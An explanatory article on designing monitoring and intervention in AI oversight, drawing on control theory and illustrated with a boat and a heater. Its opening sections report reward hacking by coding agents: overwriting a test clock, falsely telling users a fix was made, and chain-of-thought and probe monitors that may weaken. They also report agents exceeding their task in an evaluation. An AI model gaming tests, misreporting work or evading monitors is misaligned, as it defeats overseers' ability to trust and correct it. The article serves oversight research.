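# When monitoring and intervention in AI oversight can and cannot be designed separately

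## Monitoring and intervention in AI oversight

Overseeing an AI system means monitoring what it does and intervening, based on what is observed, to prevent or limit harm. The overseers may be engineers at the company that trained the model, staff of an organisation that uses it, or outside testers, and they increasingly rely on other AI models to do the monitoring. Designing the monitoring first and choosing the interventions afterwards is convenient. Control theorists, who study how to steer systems whose state cannot be fully observed, use the term *separation* for cases where this approach works as well as designing both together. Whether separation holds for AI oversight depends largely on whether the overseers' interventions also change what they can learn later.

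### A coding agent that may cheat

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write code and run commands, to speed up a slow program. Automated tests check the program's answers and its running time. The agent can pass the tests by finding a better algorithm or by overwriting the clock that the tests use, so that slow code appears fast.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues used tasks of this sort in which the required speed was impossible to reach honestly, so a pass proved that the model had cheated. In one transcript, the model wrote before answering that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating" (monkey patching is replacing part of a program while it runs). In another, the model hacked the tests, wrote nothing suspicious along the way, and told the user that it had made the fix.

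The *state* is what the overseer wants to know but cannot see directly, either whether the agent cheated on this job or, more broadly, how prone the model is to cheating. A *monitor* is any procedure for judging the state from what the overseer can see of the system. An *intervention* is any action the overseer takes on the system, from blocking one output to retraining or discarding the model. The overseer's *belief* is the probability distribution over the state, given everything the overseer has observed and done so far.

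Suppose an overseer expects one job in ten to contain a cheat, and has a monitor that flags 90% of cheats and 20% of honest jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 cheats and 180 of the 900 honest jobs. A flag therefore raises the probability of a cheat from 10% to 90 in 270, or one in three, and no flag lowers it to 10 in 730, or about 1.4%. Both figures depend on error rates that are specific to this monitor and this model. If the overseer has retrained the model since measuring those rates, the absence of a flag may be weaker evidence that a job is honest, which is why the definition of belief includes what the overseer has done.

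### What monitors read and what overseers can do

A monitor for the coding agent could read the final output (the new program and the message to the user), the agent's actions (the commands it ran and the files it edited) or the test results. Actions are enough to show wrongdoing when they are plainly incriminating, but an edit to a timing function can look like ordinary maintenance. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report based on 25 expert interviews, calls monitoring of actions a floor for oversight that is insufficient on its own.

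Many monitors therefore also read the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can be informative. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word they produce. A series of steps too long for those layers has to go through words the model has already written, so on hard enough problems the text works as the model's memory. On easier problems, the model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and that tendency can disappear. It is not obvious whether overwriting a clock is hard enough to require written reasoning.

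Guan and colleagues found that monitors shown only the chain of thought did considerably better than monitors shown only actions and answers. The chain-of-thought monitors missed cases mainly in tasks where the model only had to lie about having finished, which takes little reasoning. Those results cover models up to the GPT-5 generation, and chains of thought have since become harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra can also complete many more tasks with no written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found in UK AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they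 had expected.

The remaining source is the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for instance, whether the model is deceiving someone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with probes as the bottom layer, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one leading AI agent to watch another is now typical.

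When the coding agent gives a suspicious answer, the overseer can intervene by blocking it, asking for another attempt, or handing the job to a human programmer. The overseer can also take away the agent's permission to edit the tests, or its internet access. More drastic interventions are to retrain the model so that it cheats less, go back to a copy saved earlier in training, or discard the model. Overseers often combine these with changes to the monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded after agents in one of its own cyber evaluations acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of the work.

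### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Retraining usually involves *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common recipe for reasoning models, in which the model first learns to imitate long worked examples of reasoning and then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code with tests. Korbak and colleagues note that if the reward depends only on the result, the only direct pressure on the chain of thought is to help reach a high-scoring result.

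*Reward hacking* is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If "all tests pass" earns full reward, overwriting the clock earns as much as writing a better algorithm, and training strengthens whichever of the two the model happens to try. Training can therefore change the state the overseer is trying to discover, by creating a tendency to cheat that the model did not have before. Developers use monitors to catch this. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought for reward hacking. Models have often stated the intent to cheat openly in their reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues quote examples such as "Let's hack".

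### Measuring monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer a property of a model's behaviour from what it receives. Guan and colleagues stress that it depends on both the model and the monitor. If a model writes out all its reasoning in French, a monitor that can't read French will learn nothing from it. The written reasoning doesn't have to be complete. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, any monitor that can work out that step can still follow the reasoning.

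To put a number on monitorability, Guan and colleagues combine two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual cheats that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest jobs that it leaves alone. Their score, g-mean squared, is the product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The monitor in the calculation above has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags by the toss of a fair coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of TPR and TNR. Guan and colleagues square this mean so that failures lower the score more.

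They rejected the more familiar accuracy and F1 measures because both change with the frequency of cheating, even when the monitor's two rates stay the same. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct. For the monitor above, F1 is about 0.49 with 100 cheats in 1,000 jobs and about 0.86 with 500, while g-mean squared is 0.72 in both cases. Anyone who compares a model before and after training needs a measure that stays constant in this way, because training usually changes how often the model cheats, and the comparison should show whether the remaining cheats have become harder to detect.

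The score can be computed only on tasks where the overseer knows the truth, which is why it uses impossible tasks. It also weights the two kinds of error equally. A monitor with the rates reversed, 0.8 and 0.9, would also score 0.72, although one overseer may worry most about missed cheats while another lacks the staff to investigate false alarms. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the response takes little effort, such as asking the model for another attempt. The right threshold for an alarm therefore depends on the response. The monitor can still be designed separately if it reports a probability and whoever chooses the response sets the threshold, but if it reports only yes or no, its designers have already set the threshold.

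### Monitoring and intervention as two processes

People who write about human oversight for managers and regulators divide the work the same way engineers do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names monitoring and intervention as the two fundamental processes of oversight. Monitoring gives overseers knowledge. They look for cues and accumulate evidence until they have enough to justify acting, which is an informal version of a belief crossing a threshold. Intervention gives them causal influence. Each process has its own preconditions. Monitoring requires that the right cues be available and that overseers notice and correctly interpret them. Intervention requires that overseers be able to act and that a workable action exist.

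Gaube and colleagues connect monitoring and intervention in a loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the intervention changes the system, which gives them something new to monitor. But they treat intervention mainly as a source of new cues. An intervention might also make the cues less informative, so that the same monitoring reveals less afterwards, and their preconditions do not make this possibility explicit.

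Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the distinction somewhat differently. They use "control" only for operational measures, taken beforehand or in real time, that prevent failures. "Oversight" in their narrower sense means after-the-fact review, or policy and governance, that detects failures, remedies them, or creates incentives against repeating them. The two are still connected, because oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some control, and both require that someone can detect the failure. They also mention predictive policing, where feedback from interventions can distort the evidence and mask errors. Police who patrol a district more heavily record more crime there, and the records then seem to justify the patrols.

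European law also separates the two abilities. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text of the EU's AI Act as of 27 July 2026, lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do. Point (a) of its fourth paragraph covers understanding the system and monitoring its operation. Point (d) covers disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and point (e) covers intervening or stopping the system, for example with a stop button. A provider could read these as separate design requirements and meet them one by one. The points do not mention any effect of using (e) on (a), and it is hard to see how a stop button would have one.

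AI companies often monitor first and decide how to intervene afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that flag suspicious transcripts of agents' work for human reviewers, who judge the activity and decide on a response. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims about a developer's monitors that outside evaluators could check, and explicitly leaves out blocking and other containment. This separation has practical advantages, because detection is a large problem by itself and engineers can test a detector repeatedly on stored transcripts without running the agent. However, a model in training changes depending on what overseers do with the detector's verdicts, and tests on stored transcripts can't show this.

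### Three time scales

How much an intervention can disturb later monitoring depends on how much of the system it changes, and this differs with the time scale.

Within one task, over seconds or hours, the overseer can block the coding agent's answer or pass the job to a programmer. Neither action changes the model's parameters, so unless the agent carries a memory from one job to the next, the monitor checks the same model, with the same error rates, on later jobs. Gaube and colleagues call this layer real-time oversight and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient.

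Between training runs, over weeks or months, the overseer repairs the tests, changes the reward or retrains the model. Gaube and colleagues place retraining in a layer of systemic oversight, where developers look at many cases together. The monitor's findings may then help shape the model it checks next, even if nobody puts its verdicts into the reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that when developers use chains of thought to find and patch flaws in the scoring, they may, over many runs, exert a kind of evolutionary pressure on the chains of thought.

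Between model generations, developers may choose a new architecture or abandon an old model, and either choice can remove what a monitor reads. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends preferring, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until other methods give similar insight. According to press reports cited by Davies and Bearman, GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that allows more reasoning without written text, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

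The same kind of monitor is used at all these scales. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, notes that companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. An overseer can use a flag on the overwritten clock to stop one answer today, and next month make it part of the reward for the agent's successor. An overseer who only stops answers can probably finish the monitor before thinking about the response, but the order of work may matter a good deal for one who also retrains the model.

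## When estimation and control can be designed separately

In the standard control problem for studying separation, a system's state x changes over time. At each step, a sensor gives a noisy measurement y, an estimator infers x from the measurements so far, and a controller chooses an action u. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost over all steps. The "separation principle" for such problems can mean any of three claims that need different assumptions, though textbooks often refer to it as a single principle.

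### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most general claim is that a single decision-maker who remembers every past measurement and action, and who has a correct model of the system, can compute the belief by Bayes' rule and choose each action from it alone, at no loss. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), this holds for very general models, and the main factor is the *information pattern*, meaning which data the controller has when it must decide. According to lecture notes from Caltech, the belief depends on the actions taken but not on the design of the control rule. If the controller pushed the system by 3, the calculation uses the number 3, regardless of why the controller chose it. The restriction to a single decision-maker matters because Hans Witsenhausen found in 1968 that the usual results can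 fail when two controllers have different information.

The control problem can still be hard when this claim holds, because the rule for acting may need the whole distribution as its input, and the best action may be one that improves what the controller will know later.

*Certainty equivalence* is the much stronger claim that an engineer can work out the best rule for a controller that sees the state exactly, apply that rule to the best estimate of the state, and get an optimal result. The controller's designer then needs no information about the sensor. For example, if the best rule when the state is known exactly is to push back by 0.6 times the distance from the target, the best rule with a poor sensor is to push back by 0.6 times the estimated distance.

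The third claim is that an engineer can design the estimator without knowing the control rule. This holds for the exact Bayesian calculation because the belief does not depend on the rule. But engineers usually have to choose sensors and fix the estimator's settings in advance, which requires knowing how accurate the estimates will be. The useful form of the claim is therefore that the estimates are equally accurate whatever the controller does.

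A designer can choose the controller without considering the estimator if certainty equivalence holds, and can choose the estimator without considering the controller if the control does not affect the estimator's accuracy. Full separation requires both conditions, and either can hold without the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a boat drifts along a line, and x is its distance from a buoy. At each step, the controller moves it by u and the waves move it by a random amount w. The sensor measures the position with a random error v:

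x′ = x + u + w

y = x + v

Here x′ is the position one step later, and w and v are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Let m be the controller's best estimate of x after a measurement, and let P⁺ be the variance of the error x − m. The controller knows its own action, so its prediction for the next step is m + u. The error of that prediction is

(x + u + w) − (m + u) = (x − m) + w

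The action u has cancelled. The waves add 1 to the variance, so the variance just before the next measurement is P⁻ = P⁺ + 1.

When the measurement arrives, the controller moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards y. The fraction K that gives the smallest error is P⁻/(P⁻ + 1), the prediction's share of the combined variance of prediction and sensor. The new error is (1 − K) times the old one, minus K times v, so its variance is

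P⁺ = (1 − K)²P⁻ + K² = P⁻/(P⁻ + 1)

This procedure is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. If the boat starts from a known position, the variance after the first four measurements is 1/2, 3/5, 8/13 and 21/34, which are ratios of Fibonacci numbers. Once the variance settles, the two equations combine into P⁻ = P⁻/(P⁻ + 1) + 1, which simplifies to (P⁻)² − P⁻ − 1 = 0. The positive solution is the golden ratio, so the variance settles at about 1.618 before each measurement and 0.618 after it. The calculation uses neither u nor y, so an engineer could do all of it before the boat was built.

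*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that minimising the estimation error does not by itself prove that the estimate is the right input for the controller, which needs a separate argument. Suppose each step costs x² + u², which penalises both distance from the buoy and effort. Given the data, the expected value of x² is m² + P⁺. The controller cannot change P⁺, so the remaining problem is to keep m² + u² small over time, and m is available exactly. For a boat with a perfect sensor, a calculation that happens to lead to the same quadratic equation gives the rule u = −0.618x. With the noisy sensor, the best rule is u = −0.618m.

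| Control rule | Error variance after a measurement | Average of x² | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (u = 0) | 0.618 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| u = −0.618m | 0.618 | 1.789 | 2.236 |
| u = −m | 0.618 | 1.618 | 2.618 |

The controller knows the boat's position equally well under all three rules, even though the boat behaves very differently under each. With a perfect sensor, the best rule would incur a penalty of 1.618 per step. The noisy sensor adds 0.618, which no choice of actions can reduce.

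### What each assumption contributes

Engineers call this the LQG problem, for linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. The three assumptions do different jobs.

When the dynamics are linear, the action u cancels out of the estimation error because it shifts the true state and the prediction by the same known amount. The measurement has to be linear as well. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) finds that separation can fail after a small departure from LQG, in which the action also multiplies the state inside the measurement. Suppose a boat has the sensor y = (1 + u)x + v, and the variance before the measurement is P⁻ = 1.618. The variance after the measurement is 0.618 if u = 0 and 0.217 if u = 1. If u = −1, the signal disappears and the variance stays at 1.618. Anyone designing this estimator would therefore want to know which actions the controller will choose.

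Quadratic cost ensures that only the mean of the belief matters for the choice of action. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves this in a few lines for a single decision. If an action a should be close to an unknown W, whose mean is w₀, then

E[(a − W)²] = (a − w₀)² + E[(W − w₀)²]

The cross term vanishes because W − w₀ averages to zero, and the last term does not contain a. The best a is therefore the same as if W were certain to equal w₀. With other cost functions, the best a can also depend on the spread of W. If passing the buoy on one side meant hitting rocks, the controller should aim to the safe side by a margin that depends on the standard deviation of its error, which is 0.786 in the example. Certainty equivalence then fails, but the Kalman filter and its error variance are unchanged. The engineer can still finish the estimator first, but the controller's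 designer needs to know how accurate it is.

Gaussian noise mainly simplifies the calculation, because a mean and a variance then describe the whole belief. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that separation also applies to linear-quadratic problems with other noise, though the best estimates are no longer linear in the measurements. The accuracy of an estimate may then depend on which readings happen to occur. Suppose the position and the sensor error are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A reading of 2 is possible only if both equal 1, so it reveals the position exactly, while a reading of 0 rules out no position. The controller still can't make its estimates more accurate by pushing, because it can subtract the effect of any known push from the readings.

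All of this assumes that the model is right. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent consider a decision-maker who wants a rule that also works reasonably well if the model is somewhat wrong. They find that a similar division into optimising and forecasting survives. The controller's designer can keep the same optimising step, but the forecasts are no longer simply the best estimates under the original model.

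### From Simon and Theil to Witsenhausen

The idea came from economics. *Certainty equivalence* credits Herbert Simon's 1956 paper with the term and Henri Theil with a similar result from 1954. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains that their result justifies a two-step method for linear-quadratic problems, in which a planner first optimises as if the future were known and then substitutes forecasts for the unknown values. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) limits the claim to the first period of a plan, where, under certain conditions, the best action is the same as if every uncertain element were equal to its mean. Later actions will depend on information that has not yet arrived, so the planner cannot fix them now but can repeat the calculation in each period.

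The instruction to replace uncertain quantities by their means is ambiguous. Van de Water and Willems (1981) pointed out in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* that the answer can depend on how someone writes the model. Suppose a quantity a is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so its mean is 2. If someone writes the same quantity as b², with b equal to 0 or 2, and replaces b by its mean of 1, the result is 1 instead. Van de Water and Willems avoided the problem by averaging actions. The engineer finds the best action with perfect foresight for each way the uncertainty could turn out, and the certainty-equivalent action is the average of these, given the data. They proved that the LQG problem is certainty equivalent in this sense.

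Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, trace the word "separation" to papers of 1961 and 1964, and describe a common mistake in the early literature. Authors saw the control term cancel, as it does for the boat, and immediately concluded that the error variance could not depend on the control. In continuous time that step needs a proof, because measurements and control depend on each other with no delay between them, and a non-linear rule makes the signals non-Gaussian. The proof has to rule out that a non-linear controller could extract more information from the data than a linear one. In discrete time, the controller acts only on measurements it already has, so this difficulty does not arise.

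Murray Wonham gave a rigorous proof in 1968 for a broad class of non-linear control rules. His proof also allows costs that are not quadratic, for which the control depends on the best estimate but certainty equivalence may not hold. Georgiou and Lindquist call his paper pioneering but say it needed many technical assumptions, including one about the sensors that they consider a serious restriction. Their own proof avoids much of the machinery by admitting only control rules for which the feedback loop has a unique solution for every possible course of the noise, a condition that is often hard to check.

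*Certainty equivalence* presents Witsenhausen's 1969 bound on how much worse than optimal a certainty-equivalent controller can be. The bound applies to a single decision whose cost is the distance between the action a and an uncertain quantity W. Acting on the mean of W has an expected cost of at most three times the optimum, and the ratio can come arbitrarily close to three. For example, if W is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, its mean is 0. If the only possible actions are −1 and +1, both are equally far from the mean, so a certainty-equivalent controller may choose either. The expected cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

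In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) derive upper limits on the loss from certainty equivalence in general non-linear systems with many steps, provided that the costs and the dynamics are smooth in an appropriate sense. An engineer who can't show that certainty equivalence is optimal may still be able to show that the loss is small enough to accept.

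### The theorem of Bar-Shalom and Tse

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proposed an exact condition for certainty equivalence to be optimal. It relies on the *dual effect*, an action's influence on future uncertainty about the state in addition to its influence on the state itself. Their setting keeps linear dynamics and quadratic cost but allows any measurement function, including non-linear ones. As Derpich and Yüksel restate the theorem, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of the cost weights if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect, meaning that the error variance after each measurement does not depend on past actions.

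If the controller will follow the certainty-equivalent rule from the next step on, the expected cost of all later steps has two parts: a quadratic function of the next state and a weighted sum of future error variances. The certainty-equivalent action minimises the sum of the immediate cost and the quadratic part. If no action can change the variances, the second part is constant, so the certainty-equivalent action is optimal and this direction of the theorem holds.

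For the converse, Bar-Shalom and Tse supposed that certainty equivalence is optimal even though the variances depend on the action. The certainty-equivalent action would then also have to minimise the variance part. But that action changes with the weight on effort at the current step, while the variance part does not contain this weight. They concluded that the certainty-equivalent action could not minimise the variance part for every weight, so there could be no dual effect.

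Derpich and Yüksel found the gap. If the best estimate of the state is exactly zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every weight on effort, and zero may also be the action that minimizes the future variance.

Their counterexample is a boat with a crude sensor. The boat's initial position is Gaussian with mean 0. The sensor gives no information at the first step, and at the second it shows only which side of the buoy the boat is on. The best first estimate is 0, so the certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing. Doing nothing also makes the sensor as informative as possible, because the boat is then equally likely to be on either side. With the dynamics of the worked example and an initial variance of 1, the variance before the second measurement is 2. If the controller does nothing, learning the boat's side reduces the variance to 0.73. If it first pushes the boat by 1.41,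 the variance after the measurement is 1.12 on average. If it pushes very hard, the boat's side is almost certain in advance and the variance stays close to 2. The action therefore has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence is still optimal.

The counterexample works because the initial mean is 0, which makes the certainty-equivalent push also the most informative one. If the mean were 1, the sensor would be most informative after a push of −1, which centres the boat on the buoy. The certainty-equivalent push would be weaker because effort is penalised, and the controller could do better by pushing slightly harder. The counterexample shows that the theorem's "only if" is false as stated, but a dual effect is still a good reason to doubt certainty equivalence.

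Derpich and Yüksel also propose a weaker condition and prove that it is enough for certainty equivalence in the same class of problems. Bar-Shalom and Tse required the variance after each series of measurements to be the same for every possible sequence of actions. The new condition requires only that the average variance be the same for every control rule in some set that contains both the optimal rule and the certainty-equivalent rule.

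They illustrate the difference with a sensor that is exact as long as the state stays within a distance M of zero and noisy beyond it. Suppose the dynamics and costs are the same as in the boat example, but the waves never move the boat by more than 1 and it starts within 1 of the buoy. The best rule for a visible state then always keeps the boat within 2.618 of the buoy. If M is 2.618, the sensor is always exact under that rule, so designing the controller for perfect vision loses nothing. The 1974 condition still fails, because a push of more than twice M would move the boat into the noisy region, even though no sensible controller would push that hard. But to use the weaker condition, an engineer has to know something about how the controller will behave, if only that it will keep the boat within a certain region.

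Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, studied a controller that receives its measurements over a limited channel, so an encoder must decide what to send. They proved that certainty-equivalent control with a separately chosen encoder is optimal despite a dual effect. The separated design may not be optimal if the engineer can choose actions or encodings only from a restricted set, or must hold an action fixed for several steps.

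### When future cost does not depend on the action

Whether a dual effect matters depends on whether the change in uncertainty has any consequences for later costs. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, made this into an exact condition in October 2026. Their model has a single unknown constant θ, which the controller can learn about only by acting:

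y = θu + e

The noise e has variance 1. The belief about θ is Gaussian with mean m and variance P, and after an action u the variance becomes P/(1 + Pu²). An action of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and the reduction grows with the size of the action. Because the action affects the remaining uncertainty about θ, Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition that there be no dual effect fails for every P above zero.

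At each step, the best action minimises the immediate cost plus the expected value of J(m, P), the cost of all later steps given the new belief. Wang and colleagues consider immediate costs that the certainty-equivalent action minimises. If the expected value of J is the same for every action, the certainty-equivalent action also minimises the sum, so it is optimal.

It may seem impossible for the expected future cost to stay the same when the action changes P. But an informative measurement does two things to the belief. If it lowers the variance by an amount η, it also moves the mean by a random amount whose variance is η, since the controller would learn nothing from a measurement that could not change its estimate. Suppose the future cost is J = m² + λP, where λ is a fixed number. After the measurement, its expected value is

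(m² + η) + λ(P − η) = m² + λP + (1 − λ)η

If λ = 1, the last term vanishes, and the future cost does not depend on how much the controller learns. If λ is greater than 1, learning lowers the future cost, and the best action is generally larger than the certainty-equivalent one. If λ is less than 1, learning raises the future cost, and the best action is generally smaller. Learning can't raise the future cost for a controller that acts optimally afterwards, because it could ignore what it had learned, but the case λ < 1 can arise because Wang and colleagues also allow J to be an approximation.

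When λ = 1, the future cost m² + P is the expected value of θ² under the current belief. New data will change this expectation, but on average it stays where it was. Wang and colleagues prove that the same holds in general. Among smooth functions that do not grow too fast, the expected future cost is independent of the action at every belief exactly when

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, with variance in place of time. Its solutions in this class are the functions J that equal the cost of the later steps if θ were known, averaged over the current belief. The condition therefore means that knowing θ exactly would not reduce the expected future cost. It can also hold for only some beliefs. If the future cost depends on the variance only when P exceeds a tolerance, then when P is already below the tolerance, learning more does not reduce the future cost and certainty equivalence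 is optimal.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the future cost depends on the action but happens to be lowest at the certainty-equivalent action. Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample involves the same kind of coincidence. The result covers only one decision step at a time. To show that certainty equivalence is optimal for a series of decisions, an engineer could check the condition at every step, and even a series of two can fail.

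Suppose the controller makes two decisions, each with loss (u − θ)², and begins with m = 1 and P = 1. The second decision is the last, so the controller should choose its best estimate of θ, and the expected loss is the remaining variance. That makes J = P at the first decision, which does not satisfy the heat equation. The best first action is 1.20, while certainty equivalence gives 1, because a larger action gives a clearer measurement of θ for the second decision.

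## When acting changes what can be learned

Problems like the last example, in which a larger action also gives a clearer measurement, belong to *dual control*, a theory that the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum founded with a four-part series of papers in 1960 and 1961. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) compared the basic problems of communication with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control and formulated the design problem. A dual controller has to bring the system to its target and also investigate the system so that it can control it better later. An action with a dual effect serves both purposes, but the best action for control is often a poor one for learning.

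### How an action changes the variance

The model of Wang and colleagues is small enough to show the conflict with ordinary arithmetic. Suppose an engineer wants to warm a room by one degree with a device of unknown strength. The engineer sets an input u, the device changes the temperature by θ degrees per unit of input, and the measured change is

y = θu + e

As before, the noise e has variance 1, and the controller's belief about θ has mean m and variance P. The formula for the new variance follows from dividing by u, which gives y/u = θ + e/u, a direct measurement of θ with an error variance of 1/u². For independent Gaussian sources, the precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, so the variance P′ after the measurement satisfies

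1/P′ = 1/P + u²

P′ = P/(1 + Pu²)

Here the action multiplies the unknown quantity, so it does not cancel as it did for the boat. The formula does not contain the reading y, so the controller can calculate in advance how much each action would reduce its uncertainty, but not which way its estimate will move.

### The certainty-equivalent and the cautious action

Let the cost be (y − 1)², and let the controller start with m = 0.5 and P = 1. The expected cost of an action is

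E[(y − 1)²] = (mu − 1)² + Pu² + 1

The first term is the squared miss if the estimate of θ is exactly right. The second comes from uncertainty about θ, which the action multiplies. The third is the noise, which no action can remove.

A certainty-equivalent controller treats 0.5 as the true value and chooses u = 1/m = 2. It expects to hit the target exactly, but the expected cost is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5.0, because any error in the estimate of θ is doubled in the temperature. A controller that minimises the whole expression chooses

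u = m/(m² + P)

which is 0.4, at an expected cost of 0.64 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.8. This is *caution*: the controller acts less strongly because the effect of its action is uncertain. It expects to warm the room by only 0.2 degrees, and its expected cost is not much below the 2.0 of doing nothing.

The strong action incurs a far higher loss, but it reduces the variance of θ from 1 to 0.20, whereas the cautious action reduces it only to 0.86. If the controller acts only once, the extra reduction in variance has no value.

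### What a second period adds

Suppose the engineer has to produce another one-degree change with the same device. In this last period there is nothing left to learn for, so the cautious rule is best, and with a belief (m′, P′) its expected cost is

1 + P′/(m′² + P′)

When the controller chooses the first action, m′ is still unknown, but its distribution is known to be Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1 − P′. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected cost of the second period for any first action. The last column of the table multiplies the second period's cost by ten, as if the second job mattered ten times as much.

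| First action u | Cost of first period | Variance P′ | Cost of second period | Total | Total with second period counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 3.80 | 20.0 |
| 0.40 (cautious) | 1.80 | 0.86 | 1.75 | 3.55 | 19.3 |
| 0.51 | 1.82 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 3.54 | 19.0 |
| 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 3.83 | 18.1 |
| 1.27 | 2.75 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 4.27 | 17.9 |
| 2.00 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 6.39 | 18.9 |

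With equal weights, the best first action is about 0.51. It lies above the cautious action because the first-period cost is flat at its minimum. A small increase from 0.4 costs almost nothing now, while the improvement in the second period is proportional to the increase. It stays far below 2 because the term Pu² soon grows faster than the benefit of learning. The part of the action above 0.4 is *probing*: acting partly in order to learn, at some immediate cost. (Deliberate tests of an AI model have a similar purpose.)

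Probing gains very little here, improving the result only from 3.55 to 3.54. If the second period counts ten times as much as the first, the best first action rises to about 1.27, and certainty equivalence does better than caution even though it ignores uncertainty. The two do equally well when the second period counts about nine times as much. With a large enough weight on the second period, the best first action would exceed 2.

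### Turn-off

If the engineer doesn't know whether the device heats or cools, the mean m may be 0. The cautious rule then gives u = 0, so the reading is pure noise and the variance stays at P/(1 + 0) = P. Because the mean and variance haven't changed, the rule gives u = 0 again in every later period, and the readings never show that the device works. Control theorists call this *turn-off*.

The same problem arises when the mean is close to zero. With m = 0.1 and P = 1, the cautious action is 0.099, which lowers the variance by only 1%. The certainty-equivalent action is 1/0.1 = 10, which reveals θ almost exactly but has an expected cost of 101.

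In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) explains why turn-off is worse when the unknown quantity drifts. Small actions give too little information to keep up with the drift, so the variance grows, and the cautious rule responds with even smaller actions. In the example with m = 0.1, raising P from 1 to 2 halves the action. Ritschel concludes that cautious controllers suit systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but not time-varying systems in general.

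When m = 0, doing nothing is sometimes the best action. A small action raises the loss by Pu² now and lowers it by about the same amount in each later period. With one later period of equal weight, zero is best. With two such periods, the reduction comes twice, so a small action in either direction lowers the expected total. If there is a single later period that counts ten times as much and P = 1, the best first action is about 1.3 or −1.3, and the expected total falls from 22 to 19.4. The sign makes no difference because the information depends on u². The cautious rule is flawed because it gives the same answer in all these cases.

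### Passive and active learning

The cautious controller updates m and P after every reading and bases its next action on the new values, but it chooses each action as if no further readings would arrive. This is *passive learning*, and Ritschel describes what such a controller learns as "accidental". *Active learning* means choosing an action partly for the information it will produce. The controller that chose 0.51 was learning actively, because it had averaged over the beliefs it might hold after the first reading.

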